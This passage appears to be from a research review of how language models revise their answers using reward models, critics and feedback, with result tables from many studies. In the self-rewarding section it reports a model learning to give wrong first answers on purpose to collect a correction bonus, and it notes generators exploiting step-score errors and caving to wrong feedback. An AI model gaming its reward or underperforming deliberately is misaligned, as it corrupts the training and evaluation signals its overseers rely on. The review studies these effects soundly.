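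With step scores, step 3 is the first to fall below the cutoff. The generator keeps steps 1 and 2, writes 12 − 4 = 8, and gets the correct answer, 180 ÷ 8 = 22.5 minutes. The reward model scores this version 0.93 and keeps it. But if the process reward model had missed step 3 and flagged only step 4, the generator would have restarted with the wrong rate in its prompt and probably reached 11.25 again.

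Havrilla and colleagues found that restarting and rewriting corrected similar shares of incorrect drafts, but mostly on different problems. Letting the outcome reward model choose among the draft and both revisions raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 13B model, already fine-tuned on GSM8K, from 53% to 65%. This also beat choosing the best of three fresh samples, which is a fairer comparison than the draft alone because it allows the same number of candidates.

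Both reward models were trained on the generator's own samples, with no help from people or stronger models. The only outside information was the answers to the training problems. A judge can therefore improve correction a great deal even when its training samples come from the generator it judges.

### A trained critic

A critic can also give feedback on what to change, but it has to write a full text in each round. It has to be trained with some outside signal, such as an answer key, so that it learns to recognise errors the generator misses. The Asker is a simple example, because the sub-questions it writes go into the generator's revision prompt.

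In that case, however, the sub-questions seem to have mattered less than the decision to revise. With the 7B Asker deciding when to revise but no sub-questions in the prompt, ChatGPT's accuracy still rose from 77.7% to 80.9%. When ChatGPT judged itself, adding sub-questions raised its accuracy only from 78.2% to 78.5%. Sub-questions are a weak form of criticism, though, because they list what a solution must answer but don't explain what is wrong with the draft.

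Reinforcement learning can train a critic more directly. The critic comments on a draft, the generator revises it, and an answer key or test suite checks the revision. Training reinforces the comments that led to correct revisions. After training, the critic works without the key or tests. One risk is that the critic learns to solve the problem and state the answer, so the generator only has to copy it. To test whether it helps to use a different model as the critic, researchers would have to give the same training to a copy of the generator and to a different model, then compare the two as critics.

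Critics overlap with the generative reward models that Liu and colleagues review. On some reasoning tasks, generative reward models usually choose better answers than number-only reward models built on the same base model. They also tend to judge better when the base model reasons better, especially in maths and coding. A critic much weaker than the generator may therefore have trouble finding the generator's remaining errors, although training on one type of problem can make up for some of this, as it did for the small Askers.

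### Explaining the best and worst samples

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, turn a reward model's scores into words without training a critic. Their method, TPO, works as follows:

1. The generator writes five answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The generator reads the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, labelled as chosen and rejected, and explains why one is better.
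3. It turns the explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers that follow the instructions, and the reward model scores these too.
5. The best and worst answers so far go into the next round. After two rounds, the highest-scoring answer is the output.

This takes 19 calls to the generator and 15 to the reward model. In one example, about the best universities for studying robotics, the reward model gave −0.3 to an answer that listed five universities and −6.5 to one that named only MIT. The generator's feedback was that the first answer was more comprehensive and could add details such as programmes and job placement.

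Li and colleagues also trained a version of one model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. They used the same reward model to select the answers for DPO and to guide TPO. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard figures are the percentage of comparisons the model won against a fixed opponent, with a language model as the judge, and the MATH-500 figures are the percentage of correct answers.

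| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no preference training | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| – with DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| – with TPO | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| – with TPO | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 45.7 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 57.6 |
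| – with TPO | 53.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

Longer answers seem to account for much of the improvement on AlpacaEval, where TPO raised the first model's unadjusted win rate by 23.7 points but its length-adjusted rate by only 5.2. The gains on MATH-500 are more convincing because they don't depend on a judge's preferences. But they come from comparing one answer with the best of 15, and a majority vote over 15 answers might also have done well.

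TPO seems to add something beyond selection. GPT-4 preferred its output to the best of 30 independent samples in 65.2% of comparisons, and to the best of 60 in 57.5%. On two further benchmarks, for helpfulness and safety, Li and colleagues measured quality with the same reward model that had guided the revisions, so scores would rise even if the answers only suited that model better.

This loop still relies on the generator's own judgement in steps 2 and 3. The reward model's scores show which answer won but not why, so the generator has to infer the reason. If the winner scored well because of its length, the generator may attribute the score to clarity and write the wrong instructions. The reward model limits the damage, because a new answer replaces the old one only if it scores higher. But comparing the best and worst answers doesn't reveal an error that appears in both, so the generator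 has to detect it unaided.

The contrast still helps, since a version of the loop that showed the generator only the best answer improved the reward scores less and added little for models that already had preference training. The generator must also be able to use the explanation. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward scores fell from round to round.

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO uses 9.3 petaFLOPs (quadrillion calculations) per query, compared with 72,840 in total for the DPO training. TPO therefore uses less computing than the training did until it has handled about 7,800 queries.

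None of these comparisons could detect self-preference. The generator never ranked its own samples in place of the reward model, so there is no self-judged baseline. All the candidates for a given query also came from the same generator, so scoring that generator's style higher would hardly have changed their ranking.

### Refining towards outside metrics

In *Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback*, Ramji, Lee and colleagues (2024) used several narrow measures to guide revision. They tested their method, ProMiSe, on two fairly small models, Flan-T5-XXL and Llama-2-13B-Chat, because earlier attempts at self-refinement had failed with such models.

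The task is to answer a user's question from a supplied document. The generator first writes several answers, and four measures score each one. Three of them count words that the answer shares with the document or the conversation, as rough signs that it is specific, faithful and relevant. The fourth is WeCheck, a trained model that estimates whether the document supports the answer. The answer that scores highest on the most measures becomes the draft, and the loop ends if the draft clears a threshold on every measure.

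Otherwise, the generator writes a separate revision for each quality, guided by three worked examples of a more specific, more accurate or more relevant answer. This suits smaller models because each prompt asks for only one kind of improvement. Scores on the measures then determine which revision is best and whether it replaces the draft. The loop repeats until an answer meets every threshold or the rounds run out.

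The improvements were small. On the MultiDoc2Dial dataset, Flan-T5's drafts contained 33.7% of the words in the reference answers, and its final answers contained 35.6%. With WeCheck alone, the figure rose only from 33.6% to 34.2%, and on a second dataset, QuAC, it fell from 40.2% to 38.6%. The drafts were hard to improve because each was already the best of several samples.

Longer answers may explain part of the gain, because they are likely to contain more of the reference's words by chance. With all four measures, Flan-T5's average answer on MultiDoc2Dial grew from 33 to 36 words, while the reference answers averaged under 16. ROUGE-L, which also penalizes unnecessary words, barely changed on MultiDoc2Dial and fell from 38.2 to 35.9 on QuAC.

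However, the averages don't show how refinement affected the answers it changed. In a sample of 2,551 MultiDoc2Dial questions, refinement changed only 504 answers, and GPT-4 preferred the revised versions more often than the originals. Ramji and colleagues did not include human ratings.

The three overlap measures count words without using any information about who wrote them, so they are as free of self-preference as a judge can be. However, a generator can easily score well on them by copying from the document. None of the experiments had the generator score its own answers in the same loop, so they don't show what was gained by avoiding self-preference.

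### Training the corrector and removing the judge

A reward model can also be used only during training. The DPO model above was trained on the reward model's preferences and answers in a single call. It gained only 1.6 points on MATH-500, compared with 9.4 for TPO, though the comparison is uneven because TPO makes 19 calls per problem.

Ramji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat on about 10,000 short dialogues generated by Flan-T5, many of which contained a draft, a request to improve it, and a refined answer. After training, the model's answers contained 40.6% of the reference words, up from 38.6%. Training on the same number of dialogues without refinement lowered the figure to 33.8%, so the improvement came from the refined answers.

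Using the reward model in training makes its mistakes harder to fix later. *Textual Self-attention Network* (2025) points out that preference training produces a static model, whereas a reward model that guides revision at the time of use can be replaced without retraining the generator. Training may also require a different type of reward model. Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among answers to multi-step problems. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the generator can learn to exploit errors in the step scores.

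### Self-rewarding correction

Running a second model adds cost and complexity, which is a practical reason to have the generator judge its own answers. In *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to solve a problem, declare its answer correct or wrong, and revise it if wrong.

The researchers built the training examples from the model's own output. The model attempted each problem 50 times and judged each attempt eight times, and the researchers kept only the judgements that agreed with the answer key. The model then revised its wrong answers. It also revised some right answers after being told falsely that they were wrong, and the researchers kept the cases where the answer stayed right, to teach the model to resist a mistaken verdict. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the answer key.

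With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary prompted self-correction lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.4% to 51.4%. Self-correction raised the fully trained model's accuracy from 75.8% to 80.2%. Reinforcement learning without a correction step reached 79.4%, so the advantage of correction was only 0.8 points on MATH-500, but it was 3.9 and 5.3 points on two harder test sets. The model judged its own answers leniently on MATH-500, approving 98.6% of the correct ones but catching only 47.6% of the wrong ones.

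The reward in this kind of training has to be chosen carefully. When Xiong and colleagues gave a larger reward for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right immediately, the model learned to give wrong first answers and then correct them. After 150 training steps, its first answers on MATH-500 were right 18.6% of the time and its final answers 77.6%.

Xiong and colleagues also compared self-rewarding correction with an external reward model, using two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which, Llama-3-SFT, had extra training in maths. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after revision.

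| Model and problems | External reward model judges | Self-rewarding model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 20.7 → 26.2 | 22.6 → 27.9 |
| Llama-3-SFT, MATH | 36.2 → 39.2 | 37.1 → 40.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 64.0 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 78.2 |
| Llama-3-SFT, GSM8K | 74.6 → 76.7 | 76.1 → 79.2 |

The self-rewarding models finished with higher scores each time, but they also started higher, and only they were trained in correction. They improved by a similar amount to the models with an external judge on MATH, and by about one point more on GSM8K. So the results show that a trained internal judge can match an external one in practice, but they don't isolate the effect of moving the judge inside the model.

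In a further test on MATH, the external reward model and the self-rewarding model learned from the same data, and both judged answers that Llama-3-SFT generated. The self-rewarding model also judged its own answers.

| Judge | Whose answers | Correct answers approved (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reward model | Llama-3-SFT | 66.9 | 88.4 |
| Self-rewarding model | Llama-3-SFT | 67.0 | 86.7 |
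| Self-rewarding model | Its own | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| External reward model | The self-rewarding model's | No test | No test |

On Llama-3-SFT's answers, the external judge and the self-rewarding model were almost equally accurate and led to final accuracies of 39.2% and 38.9%, respectively. But the share of wrong answers that the self-rewarding model caught was 10 points lower when the answers were its own, which is consistent with self-preference.

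Xiong and colleagues offer another explanation. The judge was trained on examples from Llama-3-SFT, and the self-rewarding model writes somewhat differently after its training, so its answers are less like those examples. The fourth row of the table could separate these explanations. If the external reward model also caught about 76% of the self-rewarding model's wrong answers, the answers would simply be harder to judge. If it still caught about 88%, the problem would lie in the model judging its own work. The cause could then be self-preference, or the model may lack knowledge that it also lacked when it wrote the answer.

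Whatever the cause, a much better judge could have improved the results. The self-rewarding model reached 46.8% when the answer key replaced its own verdicts, up from 40.3%.

### Self-judging as a training signal

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for open-ended questions, such as medical advice, which have no answer key. Each training question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weights of the criteria the answer meets make up the reward. The method then estimates how much each word contributed to the judge's decision and divides the reward accordingly, so training can reinforce the parts of the answer that mattered.

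The judge is normally a frozen copy of the generator from before training, so its standards can't drift as the generator changes. This avoids part of the self-confirming loop that Tan and colleagues studied. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with four different judges to see what a stronger judge would add. The table gives the trained model's scores on two medical and two scientific test sets.

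| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Copy of the generator (1.5B) | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

The best outside judge, with about 20 times as many parameters as the generator's own copy, was only 0.7 points ahead of it on average. This lead may be overstated, because Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct graded the tests and was apparently also the largest judge. Training with that judge could have taught the generator to meet the grader's particular standards.

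The result shows that a small model can apply a detailed rubric well enough to train itself. The rubric makes much of an outside judge's work unnecessary because it already specifies what a good answer contains, but a model reviewing its own maths solution has no such list.

The experiment was also unlikely to detect self-preference. Training compares answers by the same generator, so if the judge gave them all an equal bonus, it would mostly cancel out. The scores measure the trained generator's answers, not the judge's accuracy, and the generator writes a single answer without revising it. A self-judge could therefore do well on this test but still approve too many of its own faulty drafts in a correction loop.

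## Whether the model acts on the feedback it gets

In all of these designs the generator writes the revision, so an accurate verdict helps only if the generator can use it to write a better answer. Two well-known results on how well models do this seem to conflict. A 2023 paper found that models can often repair an error once they are told where it is, while a 2025 paper found that they often fail to use feedback even when its source has the correct answer.

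### Repairing an error in a known place

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding and repairing mistakes separately. The study collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, and people or a program marked the first wrong step in each. The people had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five language models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

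To test repair, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake. They cut each solution off just before the marked step, had the model rewrite that step until it differed from the original, with up to eight tries, and then let it finish the solution. For comparison, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. All figures are percentages.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random step | Right answers spoiled, random step |
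|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 6.7 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 11.4 | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 15.9 |

Knowing the error's location led to 1.7 to 3.5 times as many repairs as a random restart. But on every puzzle, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct them" overstates the result. The method also spoiled some right answers, because it rewrote solutions that had reached them despite a faulty step. The estimates of how often this happened are rough, since most of the puzzles had only 45 solutions with right answers.

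A judge that locates errors can help even if it is imperfect. In simulations, the repair rate exceeded the damage rate on most puzzles once the judge found the right step 60–70% of the time. A small classifier that Tyen and colleagues trained found the right step only 6–38% of the time, although it beat prompting the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggle to find the first wrong step in students' maths solutions, even when given the correct solution.

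### Feedback friction

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, asked how close models come to making full use of good feedback. Their procedure was as follows:

1. A solver model answers a question, and the answer key determines whether it is right.
2. If it is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini reads the attempt, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, the full worked solution. It then explains what went wrong.
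3. A filter masks the correct answer if the explanation gives it away.
4. The solver tries again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its prompt.
5. This continues until the solver is right or has had ten rounds.

The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks were AIME 2024 and MATH-500 in mathematics, TriviaQA and PopQA in factual recall, MMLU and its harder version MMLU Pro, GPQA, five-digit multiplication, and five-digit multiplication in base 16.

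The researchers compared each solver's accuracy with a ceiling, which was the accuracy it would reach if it acted on all the feedback, after allowing for faulty feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, after which the solvers levelled off below the ceiling. The best solvers were still 15 to 25 percentage points below it on AIME, or roughly five to seven of the 30 problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Both Claude models came close to 100% on ordinary multiplication, but no solver got above 20% on base-16 multiplication.

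Detailed feedback helped. Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME when the feedback included explanations, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it scored 96.5% with explanations and 85.9% without. Feedback from an ordinary reward model is much closer to the kind without explanations.

The GPQA result also shows that solvers sometimes repeated answers that had already been rejected. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. Maverick still failed on 14% of the questions after ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to the same one or two options. The Llama models ran without random sampling, which makes repetition more likely, but gradually adding randomness helped little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, though accuracy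 remained below the ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, this method removes the rejected options for the model, so the gain doesn't show that the model made better use of the feedback.

OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the Claude models' remaining failures by cause. It labeled 63% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset, as resistance to accurate feedback, and attributed most of the others to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

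"Resistance" may be the wrong word for some of these cases, since a model that can't multiply in base 16 may understand the feedback and still fail. The instructions to o4-mini included a category for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but the published results don't show it separately. In one published example, Scout answered that wheat was the crop that began the "Third Agricultural Revolution", also known as the Green Revolution. The feedback hinted at another crop without naming it, and Scout chose wheat again. That answer is at least defensible, because much of the Green Revolution's early success came from new wheat varieties.

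Jiang and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected them all.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too confident in its first answer | Compare the probability it gave to its first answer with its later improvement | Confidence predicted initial accuracy but not improvement |
| It resists correction on familiar subjects | Compare accuracy with Wikipedia page views for the subjects of PopQA questions | No consistent pattern |
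| Longer reasoning gets in the way | Compare five-digit with six-digit multiplication | Scout improved more on the six-digit problems |
| Some questions defeat every model | Count the failures that three Llama models shared | 36% of all failed questions on AIME, and 20% or less on six other datasets |

These tests are fairly weak because they look for simple correlations and rely on the Llama models. The last test also divides by the number of questions that any of the three models failed, so a single weak model can make the overlap look small. The researchers acknowledge they don't know the cause.

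### How the two results fit

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study used for comparison. Tyen and colleagues compared repair with no repair, while Jiang and colleagues compared it with perfect repair. Maverick began somewhere between 20% and 35% on AIME and finished at 73.3%, so it corrected roughly 60% of its wrong answers, more than PaLM 2 did on any puzzle. (It also had more rounds and much fuller feedback.)

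The studies also differed in what the model saw while revising. Tyen and colleagues deleted the faulty step and everything after it, but the *Feedback Friction* experiments kept every failed attempt in the prompt. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters. A model with access to the correct answer criticised each draft, and the criticism reached the generator in one of three ways. In the first, the generator received it as an ordinary message. In the other two, GPT-5-mini used it to correct the faulty sentence and delete the text that depended on that sentence. The generator then either continued directly from the edited draft or received the draft in a new message while the whole conversation stayed in its prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy after nine rounds.

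| Model and problems | First answer | Criticism as a message | Edited draft, old conversation kept | Continues from edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MATH problems | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, hard MATH problems | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

The difference between the last two columns, 1.6 to 8 points, is the benefit of a clean context. Old errors in the prompt therefore explain some of the friction. On GPQA the editing itself helped more, but a stronger model did the editing, so the generator had less left to fix. A loop that uses a process reward model to restart at the first bad step also gives the generator a clean context, without an editor.

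How much of the answer the feedback reveals also matters. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 problems, each scored against a checklist of about ten criteria. When the feedback listed the unmet criteria, most large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose by 79.7 points to 98.4%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the faults itself, it gained 1.8 points. The listed criteria described what the answer should contain and also determined the score, so the large gains don't necessarily contradict feedback friction. The feedback from Jiang and colleagues had to leave out the answer.

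Smaller models do worse even with explicit feedback. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points on the checklists. In the realistic conversations tested in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of problems a large model fixed from 70% to 89%. A small model gained more but still fixed only 53%, up from 26%. Training can improve how well models use feedback. Models that *MulFeRL* (2026) trained to revise using written comments made better use of GPT-4o's comments on a set of theorem questions than models trained in other ways.

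### Whether the resistance is self-preference

Models that favour their own text when judging quality might also resist correcting it. *Feedback Friction* can't show whether this happens, because no solver model received the same feedback on another model's answer.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether a model accepts correct edits to its own drafts. They used IFEval, a set of prompts with rules that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. For each draft that broke a rule, they found an edit that the program confirmed would fix the violation without breaking another rule. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A fresh model from another family made the same decision, with the draft described to it only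 as "a draft response". Neither model was told that the program had approved the edit.

Over 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points (95% interval: −12.9 to +2.7). Self-preference would make it positive.

| Author | Drafts | Author rejects (%) | Fresh model rejects (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
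| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7 | 8.8 | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5 | 15.8 | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8 | 29.8 | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4 | 43.6 | −28.2 |

The study's main weakness is that some of the fresh models were much stricter than others, which makes the gaps vary even though the authoring models' rejection rates are all similar. Taken at face value, the interval allows authoring models to be at most 2.7 points more resistant, but strict fresh models could be masking a larger effect. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Having every other family judge each draft would solve much of this problem.

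The models were also mid-tier, because stronger models make too few mistakes on IFEval. The constraints were simple and didn't depend on taste, such as whether a text is in capitals. A model might be less likely to act on feedback about its style or its argument.

When authors rejected a good edit, 38 of the 39 reasons they gave pointed to a flaw in the edit. One objection was that adding a name had spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. Some of these objections may have been correct, since the program checks only the rules.

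The study measures whether authors accept a finished correction, and they accepted about 85% of them. In *Feedback Friction*, the solver had to work out the correction itself, so its failures are more likely due to a lack of ability than to a preference for its own text.

Seeing its earlier answer can make a model less likely to act on feedback. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it another model's supposed advice. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it could see that first answer and 85.0% if it couldn't. This could be a form of self-preference, or a tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far. When the researchers replaced its first answer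 with a wrong one on a very easy task, Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

### Giving way to wrong feedback

Models can also accept feedback too easily. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different answer from another model. About half of the original answers were right, and when the original was wrong, the challenger's answer was always right. The table shows how often, on average, the models switched to the challenger's answer.

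| Form of the challenge | Gave up a right answer (%) | Corrected a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, with the model as judge | 31.1 | 55.7 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| Follow-up with only the answer, formally worded | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7 | 92.9 |

The bluntest challenge was the most likely to make the model change its answer, although it gave no reasons. It was also poor at separating wrong answers from right ones. With it, the model corrected wrong answers only about 17 percentage points more often than it changed right ones to wrong, compared with 24.6 points for the side-by-side comparison.

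A model can readily agree with feedback and still be unable to correct its work. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 97.5% of its right answers when Kim and Khashabi told it "The answer should be C", yet it was also one of the solvers that fell short in Jiang and colleagues' *Feedback Friction*. Kim and Khashabi's challenge named an answer the model could adopt, whereas the feedback in *Feedback Friction* left the model to find one.

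Kumaran and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gemma. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it adjusted its confidence about 2.6 times as much as an ideal reasoner would if advice contradicted that answer, but by about the right amount if advice agreed. Even when the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, no better than chance, Gemma usually changed its answer if its own confidence was below 77%. Telling a generator that its judge is unreliable may therefore not be enough to protect it from bad feedback.

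When an outside judge wrongly flags a correct answer, the form of its feedback affects how much harm the error does. A low score from a reward model gives the generator no alternative answer to copy, though the generator may still change a good answer because it is prompted to revise. A critic that confidently states a wrong correction is more dangerous. Training with reward models that favor agreement with users may also have taught the generator to defer. Kim and Khashabi suggest presenting the correction as an evaluation task in a new session, which in a correction loop would mean showing the draft and the proposed correction side by side.

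### When revision stops paying

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on both the judge's errors and the generator's response to them. The earlier formula for intrinsic self-correction can be extended to include the judge. As before, a is the share of right drafts, r the rate of damage and w the rate of repair, but the generator now revises only the drafts that the judge flags. The judge wrongly flags a share f of the right drafts (false alarms) and fails to flag a share m of the wrong ones (misses). If each revision replaces its draft, accuracy after one round is

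a(1 − fr) + (1 − a)(1 − m)w.

In an invented example, 700 of a model's 1,000 drafts are right. The judge flags 20% of the right drafts (140), and revision spoils 25% of those (35). The judge also flags 70% of the 300 wrong drafts (210), and revision repairs 40% of those (84). Accuracy rises from 70% to 74.9%.

With 900 right drafts, revision would spoil 45 and repair only 28, and accuracy would fall from 90% to 88.3%. Revision stops paying when the two numbers are equal, which happens at

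a\* / (1 − a\*) = [(1 − m) / f] × [w / r].

Here the right-hand side is 3.5 × 1.6 = 5.6, so a\* is 5.6/6.6, or 84.8%. The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Accuracy from 70% | Accuracy from 90% | Break-even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| False alarms halved to 10% | 76.7 | 90.6 | 91.8 |
| Misses halved to 15% | 76.7 | 88.9 | 87.2 |
| Repair and damage rates both doubled | 79.8 | 86.6 | 84.8 |

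Halving the false alarms helps the weaker generator about as much as halving the misses, but for the stronger generator, only halving the false alarms makes revision worthwhile. A generator that responds more strongly to every flag, as in the last row, has larger gains and losses but the same break-even point.

Measured rates give similar limits. On the shuffled-object puzzles, Tyen and colleagues calculate that their method would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. Their rates put the break-even point at about 87%, even though the method was given the true error locations. Xiong and colleagues' external reward model had a false alarm rate of 33.1% and a miss rate of 11.6%. Combined with the invented repair and damage rates above, these error rates give a break-even point of about 81%.

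Letting the judge choose between the draft and the revision can prevent some of the damage from bad revisions. But a judge that flagged a correct draft as wrong may underrate it again in the comparison.

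## Reward models that favour related models

A reward model that only outputs a score may still favour text from its base model, or from models whose answers it was trained on. If it does, using it as the judge instead of the generator removes less bias than it seems to.

### The base model's answers

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour text from their base models. They had eight language models answer 977 prompts and many reward models score every answer. The reward models were built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu, a set of models that the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further. Because each reward model has its own scale, the researchers ranked the eight answers to each prompt by score and averaged the ranks.

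A Qwen-based reward model may rank Qwen's answers highly because they are good. The researchers therefore checked whether it ranks them higher than other reward models do. The invented figures below illustrate this comparison, with 8 as the best possible rank.

| Reward model built on | Average rank of Llama's answers | Average rank of Qwen's answers | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
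| Qwen | 4.6 | 6.4 | 1.8 |

Both reward models rank Qwen's answers higher, but the Qwen-based one gives them a bigger lead. The difference between the two leads is

(6.4 − 4.6) − (6.0 − 5.0) = 0.8.

Both rows show rankings of the same answers, so any difference in quality affects both leads and largely cancels out. Without favouritism, the result would be close to zero, even if Qwen's answers were much better.

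In the real data, reward models in all three groups ranked answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives in Tulu's case, higher than the other reward models did. Malik and colleagues describe the preference as slight but statistically significant and show its size only in charts. The preference also appeared when they compared only reward models trained on the same preference data, so differences in that data can't be the whole explanation.

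The comparison can't show which reward model is biased. In the invented example, the 0.8 could come entirely from the Qwen-based model, entirely from the Llama-based model, or partly from each. Some of the preference may also be justified. In the same study, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.6% on maths, while one built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 69.9%. If Qwen's maths answers are better and Qwen-based reward models are better at recognising this, those reward models would be right to rank Qwen's answers higher. The 977 prompts came from a general chat set, so maths probably explains little of the result, but the preference could be justified in the same way for other skills.

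In a correction loop, a constant preference for related models would matter mainly when the judge decides whether a draft needs revision or chooses among answers from several generators.

### Text that is typical of one model

Wataoka and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to favour text that is predictable to them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined a related tendency in reward models. They measured whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that is more predictable to one language model than to others:

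1. Calculate the log-probability that language model m assigns to an answer, and divide it by the answer's length in bytes. This gives s(m). Dividing by bytes makes the result comparable across models that split text into different units.
2. Subtract the median of the same value for nine other language models. The result, Δs(m), is positive if the answer is unusually typical of model m.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between Δs(m) and the reward model's scores over all the answers.

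If s is −0.50 for Llama and the median for the other models is −0.56, then Δs is 0.06, so the wording is more typical of Llama than of the others. Plain text that all ten models predict equally well scores about zero, which is how this measure differs from ordinary perplexity.

The test used 4,800 answers from 24 language models to real users' prompts. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models, and individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.37. Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in score ranks associated with a style, about 1% for a typical pair and 14% for the strongest.

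Four of the reward models are each built on one of the ten language models, so the results also show whether a reward model favours its base model's style.

| Reward model | Base model | Correlation with base model's style | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
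| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | DeBERTa | Not tested | 0.18 |

All five reward models have their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't the base model of any of them, so none favours its own base model's style most.

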